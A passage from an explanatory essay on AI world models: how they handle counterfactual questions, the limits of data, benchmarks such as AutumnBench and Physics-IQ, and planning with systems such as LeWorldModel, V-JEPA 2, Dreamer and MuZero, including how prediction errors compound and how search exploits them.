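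In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a related failure, in which a model predicts plausible images but fails to distinguish between actions with different results. In a maze of identical corridors, for example, going left and going right look the same at first. They trained a model to distinguish such futures. It succeeded 74.6% of the time at pushing a partly hidden object, compared with 65.1% for the best rival, and 78.9% of the time in the maze, compared with 67.3%. These gains are at the second level, although the paper's title uses the word "counterfactual".

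A system that can predict the future may still be unable to compare actions. Some robot systems first predict a likely future and then infer which action would go with it. Yu proves that an ideal system of this kind, trained only on demonstrations, reproduces the demonstrator's choices, good or bad. To compare actions, it would have to predict what follows from each candidate action. If it does that, and the training records are unconfounded and cover those actions, ordinary training gives correct second-level answers.

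### Identical data, opposite answers

No amount of such training enables a model to answer third-level questions, because no record contains the results of two different actions in the same event. *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves that neither more data nor a larger model can make up for this.

The proof uses a very simple case. Let U be a hidden influence that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Action a always gives the outcome Y(a) = U. The other action, a′, gives

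Y(a′) = U in one world, and Y(a′) = 1 − U in the other.

In both worlds, each action produces every value from 0 to 1 equally often, so an agent could not tell the worlds apart even with unlimited records and experiments. If the agent takes action a and gets 0.9, action a′ would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. Because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, its best guess in the worst case is 0.5, the same as if it had never seen the outcome.

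Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the survival rate is 50% both with and without a treatment. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it in the first case, but lived without it in the second. No trial can distinguish the two cases, because nobody can both take the treatment and not take it.

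This can matter to someone who hasn't acted yet. Yang and colleagues note that records can be enough to determine the average benefit of switching from one action to another, but not how often the switch does harm. The treatment's average benefit is zero in both cases, but it harms nobody in the first and half of all patients in the second.

A generative model has the same problem. It produces an outcome from random noise, so it could infer the noise behind the observed outcome and reuse it with the other action, a′. But nothing in training ensures that a noise value of 0.9 stands for the same circumstances under both actions. If someone relabeled the noise for a′ alone, swapping 0.9 with 0.1 and so on, the model would fit all the data equally well but give a completely different answer about the past event.

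The basic fact was known before world models existed, as the paper acknowledges, and it applies to people as much as to neural networks. Anyone who feels sure what would have happened is relying on some assumption about how the world works as well as on what they have seen.

### A boat in a current

For a boat pushed off course by a hidden current, the natural assumption is that the current would have pushed it about as far on any other heading. *Counterfactual World Models* turns this into a rule:

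estimate of Y(a′) = observed outcome + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a),

where μ(z, a) is the average outcome that an ordinary world model predicts for action a. The observed outcome contains the effect of the current, and the world model supplies the effect of changing the heading.

Suppose positions are in boat lengths, east first and north second, and currents average out to zero. The world model predicts (0, 1) for a boat that heads north and (1, 0) for one that heads east. The boat heads north but ends up at (0.6, 0.8), because the current carried it 0.6 east and 0.2 south. If it had headed east, the rule estimates that it would have reached

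(0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1.6, −0.2).

The world model alone would still predict (1, 0), as if nobody had seen where the boat went. The rule uses two predictions from the same model and requires no further training.

It works if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. The motor and the current both push the boat, and neither directly changes how hard the other pushes. Over a short time h, each force contributes an amount roughly proportional to h. They interact only because a different heading takes the boat into slightly different water, and this interaction contributes an amount roughly proportional to h². For short enough moves, halving the time therefore cuts the unexplained share of the disturbance's effect to about a quarter.

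The rule is exact when the current is uniform. In simulations with eddies at least ten boat lengths long, the rule's squared error was about 2% of the error from ignoring the outcome, assuming perfect average predictions. That share rose to 49% when the eddies could be as short as 1.25 boat lengths.

In the example with U, the rule amounts to assuming the first world. Both actions have an average outcome of 0.5, so when the observed outcome is 0.9, the rule gives 0.9 for the other action too. In the second world that is badly wrong, and the rule's average squared error is four times that of always guessing 0.5.

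The researchers tested the rule on four simulated tasks: moving a robot hand, swinging a ball into a cup, reaching with a robot arm and carrying liquid. The models worked from images, and their predictions of physical quantities such as joint angles were scored by R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explain. The correction raised R² from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the actual outcome reached only about 50%. When the rule used outcomes from other events instead, R² fell to between −15% and 6%, so the improvement came from what had happened in the event itself.

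The researchers also used a planner to find, in hindsight, the action that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events across five simulated tasks, while a planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14–23%. These gains are large, but the researchers had set the disturbances to account for about half of the variation in outcomes, and weaker disturbances would leave less to correct.

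### Worn motors and sudden contacts

The rule fails for a worn motor because the wear scales the command instead of adding a separate force. Suppose motors deliver 80% of the commanded movement on average, but the worn one delivers only 50%. When told to move forward 1 metre, the robot moves 0.5 metres. The opposite command would have moved it −0.5 metres. The world model predicts −0.8 for that command, and the rule gives 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −1.1, which doubles the error from 0.3 to 0.6 metres. In the tests on the robot hand, the rule's R² fell to 11% at best with a fault of this kind, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected predictions.

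The rule also fails when contact is sudden. If a robot's pusher narrowly misses a block, the observed outcome contains almost no information about how the block would have moved after a hit. For three measures of the block's motion, the rule's R² was 6%, −16% and −44%, compared with 20–39% for predictions that ignored the outcome. The researchers used exact averages from the simulator here, so a better world model would not have helped.

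The rule doesn't work on raw pixels either, which limits its use with video generators. Adding and subtracting images of the boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of it, so the rule needs positions or similar quantities as input.

Engineers can find some warning signs in the records. For instance, a worn motor makes outcomes vary more when the commands are larger. But they can't establish from records that the rule is safe, because the two worlds with U would both pass any such check. For that, they need to know how the disturbance enters the system, have a simulator, or try two actions while the same disturbance lasts.

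Yang and colleagues propose a causal world model for robots that explicitly represents contacts, such as those that occur when a robot arm pushes a red block into a blue one. The model is designed to work in three steps.

1. From how the blocks moved, it infers hidden properties such as their mass and friction, along with any chance influences on the event.
2. It replaces the push with another action, such as grasping the red block, and redraws its graph of which objects affect which. The link between the two blocks may then disappear.
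3. It predicts the result with the same hidden properties and chance influences.

This can handle a contact that one action creates and another avoids, which simple addition and subtraction can't. But the theorem still applies, because the training encourages the model to infer the same hidden situation whichever action it starts from, and a model of either world with U could do that. Whether the answers are right depends on whether the structure built into the model matches the real physics.

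### The level that Woodward's criterion demands

Woodward's criterion requires correct answers when conditions change, so the first level does not meet it. A model trained on the operator's crossings could predict all of them correctly and still be wrong about what happens when the robot decides for itself.

The second level is enough for the pendulum. Once its length, gravity and starting position are fixed, nothing hidden affects the swing, so each change has only one possible result. Asking what would have happened to this pendulum on a longer string is therefore the same as asking what would happen to it on one. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar exception to their theorem, in which one variable copies another and experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question.

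When hidden influences matter, whether a predictive model shows understanding depends on what it is supposed to understand. Averages are enough to understand how boats drift, but understanding why a particular boat missed its mooring requires knowing where it would have gone on another heading in the same current. Woodward was writing about explanations of actual outcomes, which suggests that understanding a particular event requires the third level. A world model could then understand boats fairly well without understanding what happened to this one, much as a doctor can know a drug's trial results thoroughly and be unable to tell whether the drug killed a particular patient.

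Adding the correction gives the system an ability it lacked, and on an ability account that should count as more understanding, at least of boats in smooth currents. It counts for less on a structure account, because the system can apply the rule without working out what the current was, and because the researchers supplied the assumption that makes the rule valid rather than the network learning it. The system would also apply the same rule to a worn motor and give no sign of the error.

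### After the ice has broken

An agent that makes a recoverable mistake can often answer a third-level question by experiment. A boat that misses its mooring can go back and try another heading, and if the current hasn't changed, the second attempt shows what would have happened had it taken that heading the first time. A robot that has fallen through the ice can't go back and try another route. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point about patients who died untreated, since nobody can revive them and give them the drug. After an irreversible outcome, an agent can answer the question only by using a model of what happened.

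Suppose a 20 kg robot carrying 40 kg of cargo tries to cross a stretch of ice and falls through. Its designers want to know whether it would have got across without the cargo. Assume that the maximum load the ice could bear was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 kg. Before the attempt, the robot had an 80% chance of crossing safely without cargo. But the fall shows that the ice could bear less than 60 kg. Two thirds of the range from 0 to 60 kg is above 20 kg, so the chance that the empty robot would have got across is 67%. This calculation assumes that the ice would have been just as strong whatever the robot was carrying.

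The rule for boats gives the wrong answer here. If a fall counts as 0 and a safe crossing as 1, the average outcome is 0.4 with the cargo and 0.8 without it, so the rule gives 0 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the loaded robot had got across, the rule would have given 1.4, which can't be a probability. Falls, crashes and breakages are often sudden, so the simple correction may fail in many of the cases where nobody can try again.

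Courts face questions like this in injury cases. As Pearl explains in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a civil court treats a defendant's action as the cause of an injury if the injury would probably not have happened without it. By that standard, the cargo caused the fall.

The answer cannot help the robot that fell, but it may help the next one if the hidden conditions last. In the simulated tasks, when the same fault persisted over three moves, the correction raised success rates from 4–25% to 11–51%. When a new disturbance occurred at every move, success rates changed by −4 to 6 percentage points. Similarly, a second robot on the same pond that morning should leave its cargo behind, but after a week of hard frost, the first robot's fall would be weak evidence about the ice.

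## What tests of world models measure

Two models can fit all the same data and still give different answers about a past event, as in the example of the two worlds with U. Many tests of world models have a milder version of this problem. A test can separate a model that has learned how its environment works from one that hasn't only if it includes questions that the two would answer differently. Both would often give the same answers to the questions that are easiest to mark.

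### Legal moves without a board

The simplest test is next-step accuracy, the share of a model's next predictions that are correct. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading this test can be with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a program chooses columns at random without tracking the game. Its move is certain to be legal unless some column is full. Each column can be at any of 1,001 heights, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions. The program therefore gets a near-perfect score without using any information about the board.

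Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if its next steps are right in every possible state. But a model that is right in 99% of states may have recovered almost nothing, because two very different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns. They therefore propose two tests that look further ahead:

- **Compression:** if two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
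- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides, worked out routes between them as lists of compass directions, and trained each network to predict the next direction without giving it a street map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

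The networks did very well by the usual standards. For pairs of places that were not in the training data, 96–99% of their routes were drivable, and 97% of the shortest-route network's routes were the shortest. A probe could read the current intersection from each network's activity at least 91% of the time. But on compression, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-wandering network 0.50. The networks often treated the same intersection differently depending on the route they had taken to it.

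The researchers then drew the map that each network's routes implied, using real streets wherever they could. The random-wandering network's map had some streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that had to pass over the streets between their endpoints. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to genuine routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

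They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's chosen turns with other legal ones. When detours replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. Its training routes averaged about 40 directions, so at the 1% rate only about a third of trips would include a detour. Apparently, a single detour was enough to make most of those routes invalid.

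It is tempting to combine these results into a story about one network with an impossible map that gets lost when a road closes. But the network whose map I have just described handled detours well, and 97% of its routes were still valid with detours at half of all turns. An impossible map therefore doesn't always lead to failure on the road. The variety of the training routes seems to have mattered more, since shortest routes never include a pointless detour. (Othello-GPT followed the same pattern: the version trained on random games recovered from forced moves, and the version trained on championship games did not.)

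On an ability account, the detours are the most important result because they show that the shortest-route network could answer only a narrow range of what-if questions. The probe result is a problem for a structure account that relies on probes alone, because the network failed on detours even though its activity contained its location.

### Good orbits and bad forces

Another kind of test gives a model a new task. If it has learned how something works, it should need only a few examples to answer a different type of question about it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried this with planets. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force,

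F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had made the same step.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes a network trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. After further training on examples of the force on each planet, it predicted other forces poorly. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted these force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five didn't include distance. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

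That comparison may be a little unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network given only positions has little information about the mass. But a network that had learned Newton's law would still have predicted weaker forces at greater distances, even if its estimate of the mass was poor.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure partly to how the network received positions. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, it represented space imprecisely, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses. It learned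 Newtonian forces only when they also restricted it to the most recent positions.

Both versions should predict much the same orbit for an undisturbed planet, so a test on undisturbed orbits can't tell them apart. If a collision slows the planet down, a network that fits an ellipse to the whole record would still be using positions from before the collision, while a network that calculates forces needs only the latest two positions after it. The researchers knew which law they were looking for and chose restrictions to suit it, so their result shows that training on prediction can produce a force law, but not that it usually will.

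### Comparing generated video with real film

A generated video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. In some tests, judges decide whether a clip looks plausible. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that instead compares the generated clip with a film of the real event. It has 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives a description, usually with an opening image or clip, and generates the next five seconds.

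Four measures compare the generated clip with film of the real experiment on where things move, when they move, how much they move and how closely the pixels match. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the score uses the match between two real takes as its ceiling. If the areas of movement in the generated clip and the film overlap by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those in the two real takes overlap by 0.6, the model scores 50% on that measure.

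In June 2026, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues published *Physics-IQ Verified*, an audit of this benchmark. Of the 198 clips that models have to continue, they found that 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movement. One clip was described as showing a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, but the platform was still. They corrected these problems, changed the scoring, and retested six models, including OpenAI's Sora 2. The agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.46, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is roughly equivalent to four of the 15 pairs of models switching order. Some of the apparent differences in physical understanding had therefore come from the test itself.

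*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes the newer models Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1 as markedly better than those in the original study, which included the first Sora.

Even a perfect score on Physics-IQ would leave most what-if questions untested, because each film shows what happened in one setup, not what would have happened with a heavier ball. Testing such changes requires more films or a simulator. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) used simulators to write multiple-choice questions about the next state. The wrong options showed what would have followed from a different action or starting state, so a model could not rule them out just for looking odd. They tested 11 models of the time, including GPT-4o. All were close to chance at identifying the path of a moving object, and they tended to judge that blue objects were faster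 than green ones.

### Exploring first and answering later

In all these tests, the researchers choose what the model sees. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called WorldTest, in which agents gather their own information. An agent first explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can reset the environment to its starting state at any time. It knows what type of task will follow, but not the details. It then enters a modified version of the environment that has a goal. Only its actions there count towards the score, so people and programs can take the same test.

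AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small worlds made of coloured squares, most of them on a 16-by-16 grid. Some are like arcade games, others imitate growing plants or sandcastles, and 17 involve chance. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129.

- **Prediction:** the agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is hidden, and chooses from six options for what the hidden part contains at the end.
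- **Change detection:** one of the rules changes during play, and the agent has to identify when. A late answer earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.
- **Planning:** the agent has to turn part of the grid into a given pattern, and can no longer reset.

The researchers recruited 517 people, who together made 20 attempts at each problem, and gave five frontier models from 2025 one attempt each. They later added Claude Opus 4.6 and compared its results with other benchmark results from March 2026.

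| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| People | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (later run) | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved most on planning, where it scored 55.8%. On change detection it scored 19.8%, slightly below o3.

The human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts, not the average. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because some online participants make little effort. On a problem that people either solve or don't, the score is 100% if at least five of the 20 succeed. Even if all 20 guessed on a prediction task, the human score would be 100% about 23% of the time. The gap between a typical participant and a model is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

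Two simple programs help to interpret the other scores. One clicked and pressed keys at random for up to 1,000 steps, and reached the planning goal about 40% of the time on average. The best of the five 2025 models scored 34.9%, so some goals are evidently easy to reach by accident. The other program had a perfect world model, because it could run the true code of each world, but it still did worse than people on all three types of task. For example, it searched for plans only to a depth of ten. A low score on AutumnBench may therefore mean that an agent has a poor world model or that it uses a good one badly.

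People and models also explored differently. About 12.5% of people's actions were resets and another 12.5% were deliberate waiting, while the two combined made up less than 7% of each model's actions. People reset at least once in every world, but Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, like an experimenter who changes one thing at a time. In a world without chance, this answers an individual counterfactual directly, because it shows what would have happened if they had acted differently the first time.

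Waiting can be just as informative. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet concluded that the left arrow key moved a blue square to the right and the other three arrow keys moved it to the left. The test recording then showed the square moving when nobody had pressed anything. Claude would probably have discovered this by waiting a few turns during exploration.

Poor exploration explains only part of the gap. People triggered 92.5% of the worlds' rules on average, while the five models triggered between 69% and 83%. The models had therefore seen most of the rules in action, but they still failed most of the tasks. Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept their original hypotheses after identifying evidence against them. They accept that a further experiment is needed to show whether resetting more often improves scores.

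### From under 1% to 100%

AutumnBench's newest result is already old for this field, where scores can change quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, another interactive test, in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

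On an ability account, this is a large gain in understanding, at least of environments like these, provided that they were new to the models. The difference between 70.3% and 100% depends on the setup, so it matters whether the system being assessed is the model alone or the model with its surrounding software. An ability theorist can reasonably say that the combination understands more than the model does with the standard software. But then the 100% is the combination's score and can't fairly be compared with Claude Fable 5.2's 79%.

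On a structure account, the gain is only evidence of understanding, but it is better evidence than next-step accuracy because a list of stored answers would not cover unfamiliar environments. An agent might succeed by working out the rules and simulating its options, or by trying things and continuing with whatever seems to help. Researchers can't tell these methods apart from the final score, but they could ask the agent to predict the result of each action before taking it, or look for a representation of the rules inside the network. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience has no reason to treat the score as evidence of understanding.

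A test also cannot measure improvement beyond a perfect score. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes this problem in the original ARC-AGI, where the most able people could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so the test could not capture the full range of human ability.

### Being right sixteen times in a row

None of these scores shows whether a model that succeeds once would succeed again. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

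Their consistency score is the chance of getting 16 right answers in a row, four for each question in a family. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those six tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For five correct answers, this is 5/15. A question that a model gets right 83% of the time therefore has only a 33% chance of four right answers in a row. To get the score for a family, the researchers multiply the results for its four questions.

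The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% for consistency. If its errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, it would have got 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, so most of the errors must have been on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the rest from questions that it sometimes answered correctly.

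A model that always fails a question may lack the ability it requires, while one that succeeds in four of six tries seems to have the ability but not to use it reliably. Woodward's criterion, as formulated earlier, requires a right answer for every condition in the range, so on a strict reading, inconsistency narrows what a model understands. That reading may be too strict, because people also make mistakes. Individual people answered 90.8% of a sample of the questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and the researchers did not measure how consistent people are. On a structure account, inconsistency might mean that several mechanisms compete to produce the answer, as in the mixture Beckmann and Queloz describe.

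About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A world model can fail similarly if it starts from the wrong state. A robot that can predict exactly how much weight ice of each thickness will bear can still fall through if it misjudges the thickness. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a detail that the researchers had changed, which is closer to a failure to answer what-if questions.

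Only eight questions in *Humanity's First Exam* concern causes and counterfactuals, so it is not mainly a test of world models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so models probably make fewer mistakes on everyday questions than on these. They suggest extending the method to agents, for which one basic mistake can make a whole task fail, especially if the agent can't undo it.

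## How agents plan by simulation and how their predictions fail

A robot that plans twenty steps ahead relies on twenty predictions in a row, each based on the one before. It also needs a search procedure for choosing which plans to simulate and which of them to follow. Good predictions are wasted if the search is poor, as happened with the AutumnBench program that had a perfect world model.

### One planning cycle

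The whole cycle is easiest to follow in a small system. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. In one test, Push-T, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The agent plans as follows.

1. A network turns the current camera image into a list of 192 numbers, and does the same with a picture of the goal.
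2. The planner draws 300 action sequences at random. Each has five chunks of five movements.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the list of numbers after the first chunk, then feeds that prediction back in to get the next, up to the fifth.
4. The planner scores each sequence by how close its last predicted list is to the goal's list.
5. It keeps the 30 best sequences, works out their average and spread, and draws 300 new sequences around that average. On Push-T it does this up to 30 times.
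6. The agent carries out the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

Engineers call steps 2 to 5 the cross-entropy method. Suppose the only choice is how far to push the block, and the best push is 6 cm. If the first 300 proposals scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the best 30 will lie between about 4.7 and 7.3 cm. The next 300 proposals will cluster around 5.9 cm, most of them within a centimetre of it. Real plans involve many such choices, and the method can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

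Although a single Push-T plan can take 9,000 rollouts, LeWorldModel plans in under a second, about 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a much longer description of each image. LeWorldModel reached 96% of goals 25 movements away, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM, an earlier system of similar design.

The search method mattered more than these differences between models. Maes and colleagues kept the same world model but replaced the cross-entropy method with three methods that repeatedly nudge the actions in whichever direction improves the score. Success fell to 84% with the best method and 26% with the worst.

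LeWorldModel did worse than both rivals on an easier task, going through a door into another room. Yet the agent's position could be recovered with probes as accurately from LeWorldModel's lists of numbers as from PLDM's. Maes and colleagues therefore suggest that the predictions or the planning caused the poorer results.

### Robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used much the same cycle to control real robot arms. Their network trained on over a million hours of internet video, then learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings how an arm's movements change the scene. It planned one action at a time and observed the scene again after each. The researchers tested it in two labs absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed a cup in 80% and a box in 65%, while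 Octo, a policy trained to copy demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of two intermediate stages and the final one. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) built a much larger successor and gave it only the final picture. The larger model succeeded in 67% of grasps and 50% of lifts, but only 27% of pick-and-place trials. The tests differ in other ways, but planning a long task without intermediate pictures is evidently still hard.

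Newer designs are improving quickly. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that a system that describes scenes in terms of objects had an 86.1% success rate on a set of robot-arm planning tasks. V-JEPA 2.1, an update of V-JEPA 2, reached 35.2% on the same tasks, and 58.3% with a different predictor.

### Training a policy inside the model

These planners simulate when deciding what to do. A world model can also supply simulated experience for training a policy beforehand, as Zhu explains. Dreamer uses its world model this way. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer's fourth version on 2,541 hours of recorded play from the video game Minecraft, without letting it play the game. It first learned to predict the next frame from the player's mouse and keyboard actions, and then learned a policy by copying the players. The policy's training then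 continued inside the world model, making actions more likely if their predicted results were better than expected.

The rollouts can be much shorter than the task. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) gives a length of 15 steps for DreamerV3, the previous version, although a reward may come thousands of steps later. A second network therefore estimates the reward still to come. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula that combines this estimate with the rollout:

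R(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ)V(t + 1) + λR(t + 1)].

Here r(t) is the predicted reward at step t, V(t + 1) is the second network's estimate from the next predicted state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If λ is 0, the policy learns from one predicted step and the estimate that follows it. If λ is 1, it learns from the whole rollout, including any errors in it.

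Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only copied the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so 0.7% is low, but no earlier agent had found one without practising in the game. The DreamerV3 agents in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) all found diamonds, but they had practised for 100 million steps in the real game.

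Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in a rival model called Oasis, which added large structures that nobody had built.

After training, a Dreamer policy acts without running any rollouts. That saves a lot of time, since V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to plan each action. But a planner can work towards a new goal as soon as it has a picture of the goal, while a policy may need more training.

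### Searching a tree of moves

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, plans each move by building a tree of possible future moves. Starting from the current position, it follows a branch, favouring moves that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. At the end of the branch, a learned model predicts the next state, any reward, and how good the new state is. The program uses this estimate to update the scores of the moves along the branch, then starts again from the current position. In a board game, it repeats this process hundreds of times, then usually plays the move it has explored most.

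MuZero is trained to predict rewards, the value of each position and which moves are worth trying. This training does not require its internal state to record where the pieces are. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which used the actual rules to look ahead, at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

MuZero may therefore predict well who would be winning after a certain move but be unable to predict where the knights would be. On an ability account, it understands which moves win and perhaps little else about chess. A structure account requires evidence from inside the network, because training does not force the internal state to resemble a board.

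### How small errors grow

All these systems feed predictions back into the model, so errors go back in too. Let ε be the largest error that a single prediction can add, and let L be the factor by which each step can multiply an error that is already there. The total is at most ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. After H steps, it is at most

ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

as long as L is not exactly 1, in which case the limit is simply Hε.

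Suppose a model predicts a robot's position with an error of up to 0.01 metres per step, and L is 1.2. The prediction can be off by 0.07 metres after 5 steps and by 1.9 metres after 20. To keep the error after 20 steps down to 0.07 metres, each one-step prediction would have to be 25 times as accurate.

The value of L depends on the situation. Friction brings a hanging pendulum to rest at the same point wherever it starts, so early errors fade and L can be below 1. Tiny differences determine which way a pole balanced on its end falls, so L is above 1. The formula gives the worst case, but real errors often partly cancel out.

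Assran and colleagues name the build-up of prediction errors as one of two obstacles to planning further ahead with V-JEPA 2. The other is the number of possible plans. With ten actions to choose from at each step, there are 100 plans of two steps and 10²⁰ plans of twenty.

One remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts so it learns to handle imperfect inputs. When Zholus and colleagues trained RoboJEPA on two-step rollouts, larger models often did no better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. After a final phase of training on ten-step rollouts, larger models clearly did better, while small ones still left the arm stuck on the wrong side. The researchers also used sharper images in that phase, so the longer rollouts may not fully explain the improvement.

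### Why search finds the model's mistakes

The formula assumes that no single prediction adds more than ε error. Searching for the best plan tends to break that assumption, since a plan can score well either because it is good or because the model mispredicts its outcome.

Suppose a robot compares 100 routes over a frozen pond, all with a 40% risk of a fall. Its model is right on average, but its estimates for individual routes have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The route that looks safest will have an estimated risk of about 15% on average. With the travel times used earlier, the robot will expect that route to take 16 chunks and choose it over the 20-chunk detour, but the route will actually take 26 on average. Comparing more routes makes the error larger, because the lowest estimated risk among 10,000 such routes would be less than 2% on average.

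With a neural network, the errors can be much larger than that. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that optimised plans often lead a model into states that it rarely or never encountered in training. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often planners end up with plans that exploit the model's errors in this way. In three comparisons, the rates were 52%, 16% and 7%. Limiting actions to the range found in the training data reduced them to 37%, 16% and 1%. (Assran and colleagues took a similar precaution by limiting each movement of the arm to about 13 cm.)

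Overoptimistic predictions can have causes other than the search, however. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner received less reward than it had predicted, and the gap was nearly the same whether the planner sampled plans or optimised them more directly. The likely cause was a training method that biased the value estimates upwards.

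Engineers can limit the effect of prediction errors by keeping rollouts short and estimating the value of later steps, as Dreamer does. They can also retrain the model on the situations that its planner or policy gets into. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a system that does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that the policy reaches only after it has changed.

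They can also train several models of the same environment, called an ensemble, and penalise plans for which the models' predictions differ. If five models made independent errors, averaging their predictions would reduce a typical error of 10 percentage points to about 4.5. But models trained on the same records share some errors. If they were all trained on the records of the operator who could hear the ice, they would all predict a risk of 8%, when the risk for a robot choosing on its own was 40%.

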